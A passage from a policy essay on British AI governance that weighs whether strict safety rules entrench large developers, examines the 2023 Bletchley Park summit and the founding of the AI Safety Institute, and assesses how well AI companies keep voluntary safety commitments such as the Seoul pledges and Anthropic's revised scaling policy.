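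It is harder to show that such standards help the developers who write them against competitors. One of Yew and Judge's examples is Meta, which described its Llama models as open source although others disputed the label. If lawmakers accepted Meta's use of the term, the company could face lighter duties without offering the transparency that people expect from open-source software. That would harm the public and might give Meta an advantage over rivals with closed models. But Yew and Judge do not show that a voluntary safety standard has kept a competitor out of the market, and neither do Kak or Riekeles and von Thun.

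Riekeles and von Thun see strict rules as a way to restrain powerful companies, and their remedies go well beyond safety testing. They want competition authorities to investigate anti-competitive deals between large companies and AI start-ups, and to break them up where necessary. They also want heavier duties on the dominant developers, such as a fiduciary duty (a legal obligation to act in someone else's interests).

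### The rival version: strict rules keep competitors out

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law. On 15 September 2026 he said that AI companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. A legal commentary on Mondaq attributes to him the phrase "moat digging", where a moat is anything that protects a company from competitors.

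Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, whose chief executive had requested the exemption a few days earlier. His remark was about what companies wanted, and there was not yet a rule whose effects anyone could measure. In August, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he had thought competition in AI models looked healthy, with new models arriving almost weekly, and had seen greater risks in chips, power and construction. The two views are compatible, but together they amount to a warning about future rules and are not evidence that existing safety rules have entrenched anyone.

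Smaller developers have made the same complaint at greater length. In Cohere's September 2026 essay *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, chief executive Aidan Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. As a precedent, he cites American financial regulators' decision in 1975 to recognise three credit-rating firms without publishing criteria for how others could qualify. He says there were still only three 25 years later, and that they went on to give top ratings to the risky mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. He also cites a 1985 European antitrust exemption for carmakers, who had argued that vehicles were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them.

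Two days after the essay appeared, Gomez said that solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*), so he is not asking for companies to be left alone. He does have his own interests. Fortune (2026) cites a valuation of around $20 billion for Cohere once it combines with the German company Aleph Alpha, which makes it small only compared with the largest developers.

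The largest companies do not all want the same thing either. Nichols (2026) reports in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* that in July 2026 AI's biggest companies, except Anthropic, signed a letter from Nvidia's chief executive supporting open-weight models. So small firms are not the only ones that support open models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes companies and governments that use the race between nations to justify dismantling safety oversight. It would be odd for any of the largest companies to fight strict rules so hard if those rules reliably protected them.

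### What a fixed cost does to a large and a small developer

An example with invented figures illustrates the complaint about strict rules. A law requires every developer, whatever its size, to maintain a testing and reporting programme that costs £10 million a year. Legislators then consider exempting developers with annual revenue below £100 million.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost without exemption | Cost with exemption |
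|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | £20 billion | £10 million (0.05% of revenue) | £10 million (0.05%) |
| Small | £50 million | £10 million (20%) | Nothing |
| Growing, just below the threshold | £99 million | £10 million (10.1%) | Nothing |
| Growing, just above the threshold | £101 million | £10 million (9.9%) | £10 million (9.9%) |

Without the exemption, the burden relative to revenue is 400 times as heavy for the small developer as for the very large one, and it could easily make a profitable company unprofitable. The exemption eliminates this problem for the small developer at no extra cost to the large one.

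A revenue threshold that exempts small developers creates a problem for those that are growing. Suppose a company keeps 20 percent of its revenue as profit before paying for a £10 million testing programme. With £99 million in revenue, it is exempt and earns £19.8 million. With £101 million, it earns £20.2 million but must spend £10 million on compliance, which leaves £10.2 million. Its profit would not return to £19.8 million until its revenue reached £149 million. Its owners might turn away customers to stay below the threshold, or sell to a large developer that already has a testing programme. The exemption could therefore help large developers buy the small competitors it was meant to protect.

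A gradual charge would soften this. The developer could pay 10 percent of its revenue above £100 million, up to the full £10 million cost of the tests, which it would reach at £200 million in revenue. At £101 million it would pay only £100,000, and further growth would always increase its profit. A public fund or a levy on larger developers would have to cover the rest of the cost.

Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A start-up with almost no customers and £1 billion from investors could train a very capable model and be exempt from testing it. A threshold based on what the model can do would cover the start-up, and seems better if the law is meant to prevent accidents. The start-up would then have to pay the fixed cost of testing, but comparing that cost with revenue exaggerates the obstacle for a company trying to reach the frontier. If the start-up spends £500 million on training,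 a £10 million testing programme adds 2 percent. The same bill would be a serious barrier to a company that makes modest models.

Moving safety duties onto the businesses that adapt these models would be a poor way to spare developers the compliance costs. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyses a mathematical model of a general-purpose AI developer and the specialists who build on its technology. In this model, weak standards for the specialists alone could make the final product less safe than having no standards. Appropriate standards for both groups improved safety and performance. The result is theoretical and depends on the regulator choosing the standards well, but it is a reason to doubt that regulating only the use of AI is a cautious compromise.

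### When both versions are true, and when they conflict

Yew and Judge, like Gomez, use credit-rating agencies as a precedent. They emphasise that the agencies took money from the banks whose bonds they rated, which gave them a reason to rate those bonds generously, while Gomez emphasises that the regulator made it hard for other agencies to compete. Both criticisms can apply to the same arrangement. If a law accepted AI safety certificates only from three approved auditors, and developers chose and paid them, the certificates might be too expensive for a small developer and too lenient to protect the public.

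In such a case the remedies are compatible, and the regulator could make the system both stricter and easier to enter. It could publish the criteria for approval, admit any auditor that meets them, and assign auditors to developers so that no developer can pick a friendly one.

The two versions conflict when a good test is unavoidably expensive. Imagine an independent test that catches most serious faults and costs £10 million per model. Requiring it takes a safety decision away from developers, as critics of self-regulation want, but also makes it harder for small developers to compete. Someone has to judge whether the accidents prevented are worth the competition lost. Public money can reduce the conflict by covering part of the cost, but not if the test also delays every model by six months, since a small company may run out of cash while it waits.

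Exemptions for open models raise a similar conflict. Yew and Judge see them as a way for companies to escape oversight, while a small developer may see them as protection from rules designed around its largest rivals. Both sides could accept an exemption for a model with modest capabilities. An exemption is harder to justify for a highly capable model, because it would remove scrutiny before release, and the developer cannot recall the model once people have downloaded it.

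### Would concentration exist anyway?

One reply to the entrenchment argument is that safety policy has little to do with why the market is concentrated. *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate* (von Thun, October 2023) discusses Amazon's plan to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which had agreed to use Amazon's cloud services and chips. Even without voluntary safety policies, a newcomer would need money and hardware on this scale. Kak, Riekeles and von Thun themselves all name these needs as causes of concentration.

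This reply is persuasive about market power, and it counts equally against the claim that strict safety rules are what keep competitors out. It is a much weaker defence of self-regulation, because where only a few companies can supply the most capable models, customers who distrust one company's safety tests have few alternatives. Riekeles and von Thun argue that even a competitive market would have a limited number of providers, so regulation must impose duties on the dominant ones.

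The other reply is that nobody can replace the developers' expertise. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, warned that public regulation moves much more slowly than AI and that governments have limited funds to keep up. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time, but the warning is hard to dismiss as self-interested, because he and Gillian Hadfield proposed a market in which private regulators compete to provide oversight under government supervision, rather than self-regulation by developers.

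A regulator can question a company's engineers, require access to its models and still make the final decision itself, provided it employs enough people who can tell when an answer is wrong. If it excluded developers, it would know less about their models. AISI already has some staff with this expertise, but it lacks the power to question engineers, require access or make the final decision.

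## The 2023 UK AI Safety Summit

Ministers designed AISI without the power to compel companies to share their models. They launched it at the AI Safety Summit, which brought governments, companies, academics and campaigners to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Before the summit began, critics accused large technology companies of dominating it. The government published the guest list, the agreements and summaries of the discussions, so there is more evidence for judging this accusation than there is for most meetings between ministers and industry.

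### Sunak's reasons for not rushing to regulate

Rishi Sunak (2023) set out the government's approach in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October, a week before the summit. He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of it completely. He said that the only people then testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, that they did not always understand what their models might become capable of, and that competition gave them a reason to build quickly. He concluded that "we should not rely on them marking their own homework" and that only governments could properly assess the risks to national security.

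Sunak nevertheless said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He cited a presumption in favour of innovation, which he called a point of principle, and argued that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The government would first learn to test models itself, through a new AI Safety Institute.

Officials' ignorance is a good reason not to write detailed technical standards, but a much weaker reason not to pass a short law giving a public body access to new models before release, because officials need that access to learn. Sunak did not discuss such a law, and said instead that the companies had already trusted Britain with "privileged access to their models".

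One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre complained that Sunak had said AI firms should not mark their own homework, yet seemed content to let them carry on doing so. This is slightly unfair, since a government laboratory would allow someone other than the companies to test their models. But the companies could still decide whether to submit them for testing.

### Who attended

The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 120 organisations and governments that had confirmed their attendance, not counting the British hosts.

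| Group | Number on the list | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 38% |
| Industry and related organisations | 40 | 33% |
| Governments | 27 | 23% |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 6% |

Industry therefore had a large presence but not a majority. DIGIT reported that Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, had expected about 100 people, roughly split between ministers, heads of frontier AI companies, academics and civil society. About 150 people came. Some organisations must have sent more than one person, so the proportions of attendees may have differed from those in the table.

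Half of the 40 industry organisations at the summit had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), and 34 were technology companies. Their interests varied, as they included OpenAI and Google DeepMind, chip designers, the open-source group EleutherAI, and Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour.

The academic and civil society group included sharp critics of the industry, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. However, the list contains no trade unions or human rights groups such as Amnesty International and Liberty. Stephanie Hare overstated the problem when she wrote in RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit* that civil society was "noticeably absent", but she was right that unions were absent.

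The second day was more exclusive, with the prime minister due to convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts", according to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* (2023). The agreement on testing dates from that day. At least one outspoken critic, Amba Kak, was present and gave her speech on the concentration of power.

### What governments and companies agreed

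The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to a joint statement, which the UK Government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also said fairness, bias, privacy and human rights needed attention. The signatories agreed that developers of frontier AI had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

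The Declaration placed no legal duty on any developer. Governments resolved to study the risks together and build policies suited to their own circumstances. They encouraged companies to be transparent about how they measured and limited dangerous capabilities, and recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

Leading developers had made some promises of their own a few days earlier, when they published their safety policies on 27 October. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had asked for the policies in September. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* names six companies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Later official accounts add a seventh, Inflection.

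On the same day the government released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a list of good practices. One was "responsible capability scaling", under which a company decides in advance which risks to monitor and at what level of danger it would slow down or pause. Officials said they had collaborated on the list with companies, academics, research institutes and civil society, and described it as a point of reference, not a policy that companies had to follow.

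In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the six policies with the government's 42 practices. Their team of 15 researchers gave two points where a policy clearly met a practice, one where it might have, and none where it failed. Anthropic scored 82 percent, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75, OpenAI 74, Amazon 58 and Meta 48. Only Anthropic had published a capability scaling policy. No company met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine its training data. All six met the practice of doing safety research, but the reviewers thought that practice might be too vague.

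These scores measure how well some documents matched a list, not how safely the companies behaved, and the reviewers worked quickly. The government obtained a set of published policies within weeks by asking for them, but the scores show large gaps between what it recommended and what companies said they were doing.

On 2 November ten countries and the EU reached an understanding on testing with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China did not take part. According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants agreed that tests should take place before and after release and cover national security, public safety and harm to society. Governments planned to invest in their own testing capacity, "depending on their circumstances", and to share results with other countries where it was safe.

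The companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next iteration of their models, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Neither document defines "appropriate" or specifies how much access testers should get and how long before release they should get it. Nor does either document specify what should happen if a government finds a model dangerous but the company still wants to release it.

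### The founding of AISI

The new institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. Its founding paper, the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), makes a strong case that it was needed, because most tests of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them and no outsiders, including governments, could verify the results.

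The same paper states that AISI would not be a regulator, take responsibility for decisions to release a model, or declare any system "safe". Its work would "depend on access to frontier AI systems", which the leading companies had pledged to the taskforce earlier that year. The government would try to extend that pledge to the institute.

Officials also planned for companies to share their expertise with AISI, possibly by lending it staff. This could help the new laboratory, which needed people who understood the models, but it could also lead officials to adopt the companies' assumptions. The plan alone is not evidence that they did.

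The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection and Amazon Web Services praised AISI in the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, as did senior executives from Meta and Microsoft. Their praise is weak evidence that the institute did not threaten them, because independent testing can also help a company that wants customers to trust its products.

### Exclusion, established harms and capture

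Critics of the summit had different complaints, and some of their remedies would have done little for the others.

On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, human rights groups and academics, sent an open letter to Sunak. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for public influence over data and AI, coordinated it with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. Cantwell-Corn reports in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* that the signatories objected that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They also thought it focused too much on remote risks from frontier systems, "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They were more worried about an algorithm dismissing a worker or a lender judging someone unfairly by their postcode.

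The guest list supports the complaint about workers. The complaint about remote risks looks weaker after the break-ins of 2026. But workers unfairly dismissed by an algorithm in 2023 needed protection whether or not those risks were real.

A group of civil society participants published a second criticism on the summit's first day, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *UK AI Safety Summit Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). Its 12 signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, who chaired one of the summit's roundtables. They acknowledged that governments had invited only a small subset of civil society. They mainly called for enforceable regulation, starting with harms for which there was already a decade of evidence, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy.

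Unlike Sunak, they did not think uncertainty about future models justified waiting. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws, require independent testing, make companies liable when things went wrong and give regulators new powers to impose sanctions. They also wanted research that informs policy to be clearly independent of industry, a standard that would have made it hard for AISI to borrow staff from the companies whose models it tested.

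Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, made the most direct accusation when he said that companies were trying to "capture" the meeting and avoid real limits. Conjecture was on the guest list, so he was not complaining about being excluded. A law on automated dismissals would have helped the people in the open letter but would not have imposed the limits Leahy wanted.

Leahy was right that the summit produced no binding limits, but his charge also needs evidence about what ministers would have done without the companies' influence.

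### The defence of the summit

In his closing speech, Sunak claimed four achievements: a shared statement on the risks, an international scientific report, an agreement on testing and a series of further summits (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). He pointed out that some people had said Britain should not invite China and others that it would never reach an agreement with China. Britain did both, and China also backed the scientific report but did not join the agreement on testing.

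The scientific report was also a substantial result because it gave governments a source of evidence other than the companies. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, would lead an international group of academics, advised by experts nominated by the participating countries. The group would summarise existing research but make no policy recommendations.

The testing body is the best part of the defence. The British government says that before 2023 no G7 government had a team that could evaluate the risks of frontier models. Without people who could test models, even a regulator with strong powers would have had to rely on the companies' own results. Britain built this expertise first, and any later regulator could use it.

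That is a good reason to found AISI, but it does not explain why AISI had to depend on companies' consent. The government could have set up AISI in November 2023 and promised to pass a law on access later. Sunak might have replied that such a promise would discourage investment or damage relations with companies that were already cooperating. These concerns are reasonable, but neither is about understanding the technology.

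Participants did discuss binding rules at the summit. Donelan chaired a roundtable on what developers should do. Its published summary, in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), describes company policies as "just the baseline" and no replacement for government standards and regulation. Participants in another roundtable raised the possibility of pausing some frontier development. On the second day, several participants suggested putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing "in due course", and someone proposed requiring companies to prove some models safe before release. The government published these ideas but left them for later meetings.

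### Applying the capture test

Companies had access to the summit. They made up a third of the organisations on the guest list, and ten of them helped to shape the testing agreement, while no union attended. This is a fair reason to criticise how the government chose its guests, but none of the test's four questions can be answered from it, because ministers could have invited unions and still left release decisions to developers, or met only developers and then imposed strict rules on them.

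Before the summit, Sunak said in a speech that developers should not be the only ones testing their models, which provides a standard for judging the public interest. In a survey the government published on 27 October, 76 percent of British respondents also wanted independent experts to test powerful AI. It is harder to say whether the public interest also required a statute at that point. The communique's signatories had a strong case for one on established harms, for which there was plenty of evidence. For frontier models, a law on access would have served Sunak's aim better than promises, but a detailed licensing system might have been premature.

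In March 2023, the government published a white paper that set out a "pro-innovation" approach and split responsibility for AI between existing bodies, as Rappler reported. It had no frontier AI law that the summit could weaken. By November, it had added a testing institute and an agreement with ten companies, and its emphasis had changed. Viscount Camrose, a minister, later acknowledged to a UK Parliament committee that policy had shifted towards safety after the white paper, although he thought the shift was perhaps one of tone rather than substance.

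Policy moved towards independent testing after March but stopped well short of guaranteeing it, which suited the companies. A critic could still argue that the industry prevented a law that ministers would otherwise have proposed. That would be corrosive capture, but proving it would take evidence that ministers were seriously considering such a law.

The choice of subject may also have shifted. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee said that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, and warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The committee wanted more attention to both near-term risks and commercial opportunities, so it was not simply asking for stricter rules. A focus on frontier models could help their developers by making them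 the main experts in the discussion. But it also drew the government's attention to the dangers of their products, which an industry that only wanted to avoid government interference would be unlikely to seek.

There is some evidence that industry influenced the government's actions. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023 to discuss the risks of AI and "the right approach to governance", according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). They also discussed voluntary measures that the companies were considering. In September, according to the UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), his representatives began talks with countries and leading AI companies, while Donelan hosted a roundtable for civil society. Sunak's argument that the technology was too poorly understood for legislation also resembles OpenAI's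 statements that year about the "nascent" science of testing.

The timing suggests that the May meeting did not cause Britain's policy. The white paper came two months before the meeting and the taskforce one month before, so the main features of the policy were already in place. The companies may have influenced ministers earlier, but ministers also had their own reasons to avoid legislation. In his speech, Sunak praised Britain's tax regime for investors and noted that the leading AI companies had chosen the country for their European headquarters. He might have avoided legislation to attract that investment even if no one had asked him to.

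The charge that companies captured the summit remains unproven because the published documents leave out the evidence that could settle it. Minutes of the May meeting and the autumn talks would show what the companies asked for. Earlier drafts of the testing agreement would show whether anyone removed a firmer promise, and at whose request. Advice to ministers from before March 2023 could reveal whether officials had recommended a statute and, if so, why ministers rejected it. There is also no evidence that any company made access to its models conditional on Britain not legislating, though the government depended on that access and such a threat could have been effective.

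The voluntary approach did persist. In 2024 sixteen companies signed further commitments, which the British government presented as an expansion of the Bletchley agreement (Mobile World Live, 2024). Britain still had no frontier AI statute at the start of December 2026. By then, three years of testing had made it much harder to argue that the government knew too little to legislate. If industry pressure kept the voluntary approach in place after that argument weakened, evidence of it is more likely to come from those later years than from the two-day summit.

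## Whether voluntary commitments are kept

If companies keep their promises, Britain's reliance on voluntary commitments may do the public very little harm. The government can test models and read safety plans without waiting for Parliament to legislate, and a critic who calls this corrosive capture would struggle to say what anyone had lost. The lack of a statute matters much more if companies drop their promises once keeping them becomes expensive.

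### What makes a voluntary scheme work

A voluntary scheme is most likely to work when its promises are specific, outsiders can verify them, a company that breaks them faces consequences, and the government seems ready to legislate if the industry fails.

Almost any conduct would satisfy a company's promise to "work closely with AISI on safety". If the company instead promises to hand over every new model at least 30 days before release, anyone who knows the handover and release dates can tell whether it kept the promise. But verification changes little unless breaking the promise has consequences, such as lost customers, expulsion from a trade body or publicity that makes it harder to hire good engineers.

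The threat of a law puts less pressure on any one firm than on the industry as a whole. Each firm would like to avoid legislation, but it saves money by leaving the work of keeping commitments to others, and its own neglect makes a new law only slightly more likely. The threat can therefore fail to make firms keep their commitments even if they all believe it.

Regulation, or the prospect of it, can also help employees who want their company to behave better. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people who worked or had recently worked on AI ethics at technology companies in the United States. They had little authority over products and got further when they could present a change as preparation for regulation or as quality control. Other concerns were hard to advance. These interviewees worked on AI ethics in general, but a frontier safety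 team that wants to delay a launch probably has a similar problem.

### Chemicals and cars

The chemical industry created its Responsible Care programme in the 1980s, when its reputation was poor and the leak at Bhopal in India had killed thousands of people. Members of the main American trade association had to adopt codes of practice on safety and pollution. In its early years the programme had no independent verification and no real sanctions for members that ignored the codes.

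Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with chemical firms outside it, using the toxic emissions that American plants had to report to the government. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested that they improved more slowly, so membership was a poor guide to conduct. Without this comparison, observers could easily have credited the programme with any general fall in pollution.

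The European car industry made a much more specific promise in 1998, when its trade association agreed with the European Commission to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter below the 1995 level of roughly 186. Public authorities collected the data, and the Commission had said it would legislate if the industry fell short. The average for 2008 was about 154 grams, so the industry achieved about 70 percent of the promised cut.

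The target applied to the industry as a whole, and no individual carmaker faced a penalty for missing it. A company that sold heavy cars could hope that makers of small ones would bring the average down. A 2009 regulation then gave each manufacturer its own target and set financial penalties for excess emissions. It aimed for an overall average of 130 grams by 2015, which the industry reached two years early.

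The binding limits were only partly successful. The gap between emissions in the official laboratory test and on the road widened over the same period, so part of the measured improvement didn't happen on the road. A penalty gives companies a reason to do well on the test, but if the test is poor, the results will be too, whether the target is voluntary or binding. Still, the voluntary agreement met most of the conditions for success, and more than a decade passed between the promise and a law. An industry that wants to postpone regulation could gain a lot from a promise it only partly keeps.

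### What AI companies promised

The first major AI commitments to a government were the ones the White House obtained in 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July, eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined a year later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out the eight promises. Companies would:

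- test their models for dangerous behaviour, with internal and external testers
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people to recognise AI-generated content
- report publicly on what their models can do and how safe they are
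- research the risks to society
- use AI to address major social problems, such as climate change

The companies said they intended to follow these commitments until regulation covered the same issues. Nobody was responsible for monitoring compliance, and the wording was often vague. For example, a promise to "empower" trust and safety teams could mean giving them a veto over a launch or inviting them to more meetings.

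The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, went further on severe risks. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later rose to twenty. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), each signatory agreed to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below a threshold. The companies agreed to publish these thresholds and procedures in safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025.

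The Seoul commitments were more specific than the Bletchley testing agreement, since anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. But the most important promise, to keep risks below the thresholds, still depended largely on each company's own judgment.

### What the compliance studies measured

Wang and colleagues broke the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They gave a company a point for each indicator that its public documents showed it had met. The 16 companies averaged 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, took the top six places with at least 60 percent each.

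The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 percent. Of the 16 companies, only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero. Several of the other 11, such as Adobe and Salesforce, are not known for training frontier models, and Wang and colleagues say this promise suited some signatories badly. That excuse is weaker for Meta, which also scored zero.

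A score of zero in this study means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Companies had promised to publish reports about their models, but not to show publicly that they had kept every other commitment, and they have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights. The evidence also stops at the end of 2024, only five months after Apple signed, and much has changed since. The 53 percent figure is therefore a fair measure of how much the public could confirm, which may differ considerably from what companies did.

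The study also has no comparison group like King and Lenox's non-members. A company might have tested its models and paid people to report flaws without signing anything, so even a perfect score would not by itself show that the commitments worked. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months later on what they did, and that commitments make clear whether companies changed their conduct as a result.

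In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, assessed the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. They studied the companies' promises rather than their conduct. They used 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

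| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for combining the best practices of all 12 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The right-hand column shows that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent overall, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the missing practices are mostly ordinary ones. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and most had no executive responsible for risk, though neither practice requires a breakthrough in the science of testing.

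Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. No company scored above 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. An outsider who reads such a framework cannot predict what the company will do or judge afterwards whether it kept its commitment.

The percentages deserve some caution. In 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues gave Anthropic's safety policy 82 percent against the British government's list of good practices. The difference between 82 and 34 percent mostly reflects the different criteria used. SaferAI's criteria build on a framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study, and someone with different priorities might weight them differently. The scores also cover only what companies wrote down, and a company could behave better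 or much worse than its written policy.

### Broken, vague and withdrawn promises

A company breaks a promise when it says clearly what it will do and then does not do it. If the wording is vague, the company can usually claim to have complied. A company can also withdraw a promise by announcing that it no longer considers itself bound. These three cases need different remedies, though critics tend to call them all broken promises. Penalties deter clear breaches but do little about vague promises, which need better drafting so that a breach can be established. Only a binding obligation removes a company's freedom to withdraw.

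The clearest breach on record is some signatories' failure to keep the simplest Seoul commitment, which was to publish a safety framework. By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories had still not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. They included all three Chinese signatories: MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. The leading American developers had all published theirs, so the breach is weak evidence about whether the companies closest to the frontier keep their commitments. But it shows how weak the sanctions were, because companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty under the commitments.

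The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is less clear-cut. Google let the public use the model in March 2025 but published its model card, which describes the model's capabilities and safety tests, some weeks later. Google said the March version was an experimental release. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that external testers, including AISI, had examined its models.

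Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported fears in civil society that a new way of releasing models was allowing Google DeepMind to avoid what it had promised. If a company can call a widely available model experimental, it can decide when its duty to explain the risks begins, even though users face the same risks whatever the model is called.

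Even so, "broken promise" is a little too strong. The Seoul commitments called for transparency but did not require a report on the day of release, and Google took advantage of that omission. There is no evidence that the delay hurt anyone. A rule requiring companies to publish safety results on the day the public first gets access, whatever they call the release, would have prevented the dispute.

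### Anthropic's pledge to pause

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI, explains that the original Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to pause if a model became too capable for the company's existing safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this pledge.

The main reason, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

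In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. By the time such trials finished, more powerful models were available. The company also said that some safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve, citing a RAND report that described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

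The new policy splits the old commitments into a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the second list on its own, though it has made some commitments that apply if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also sets public goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

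Anthropic withdrew the pledge openly. The company says that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead, had not yet arisen. It says it considered keeping the pledge on paper and defining the unfinished safety levels so leniently that it would never have to stop, but rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. That is to its credit, and the argument about pausing alone may well be correct.

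But a pledge to pause is valuable mainly when pausing would hurt the company, and competition is the most obvious reason it would. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. If strong competition is a good enough reason to withdraw, outsiders should never have relied on the pledge. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, now regards the earlier strategy of specific commitments as a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Goals are easier to adjust when the facts change, but they give outsiders even less to hold the company to.

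The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. By signing them, Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds, with no exception for when competitors carry on. Anthropic might reply that it sets its own thresholds and can take the wider situation into account. The wording probably allows this, but the promise would then constrain the company very little.

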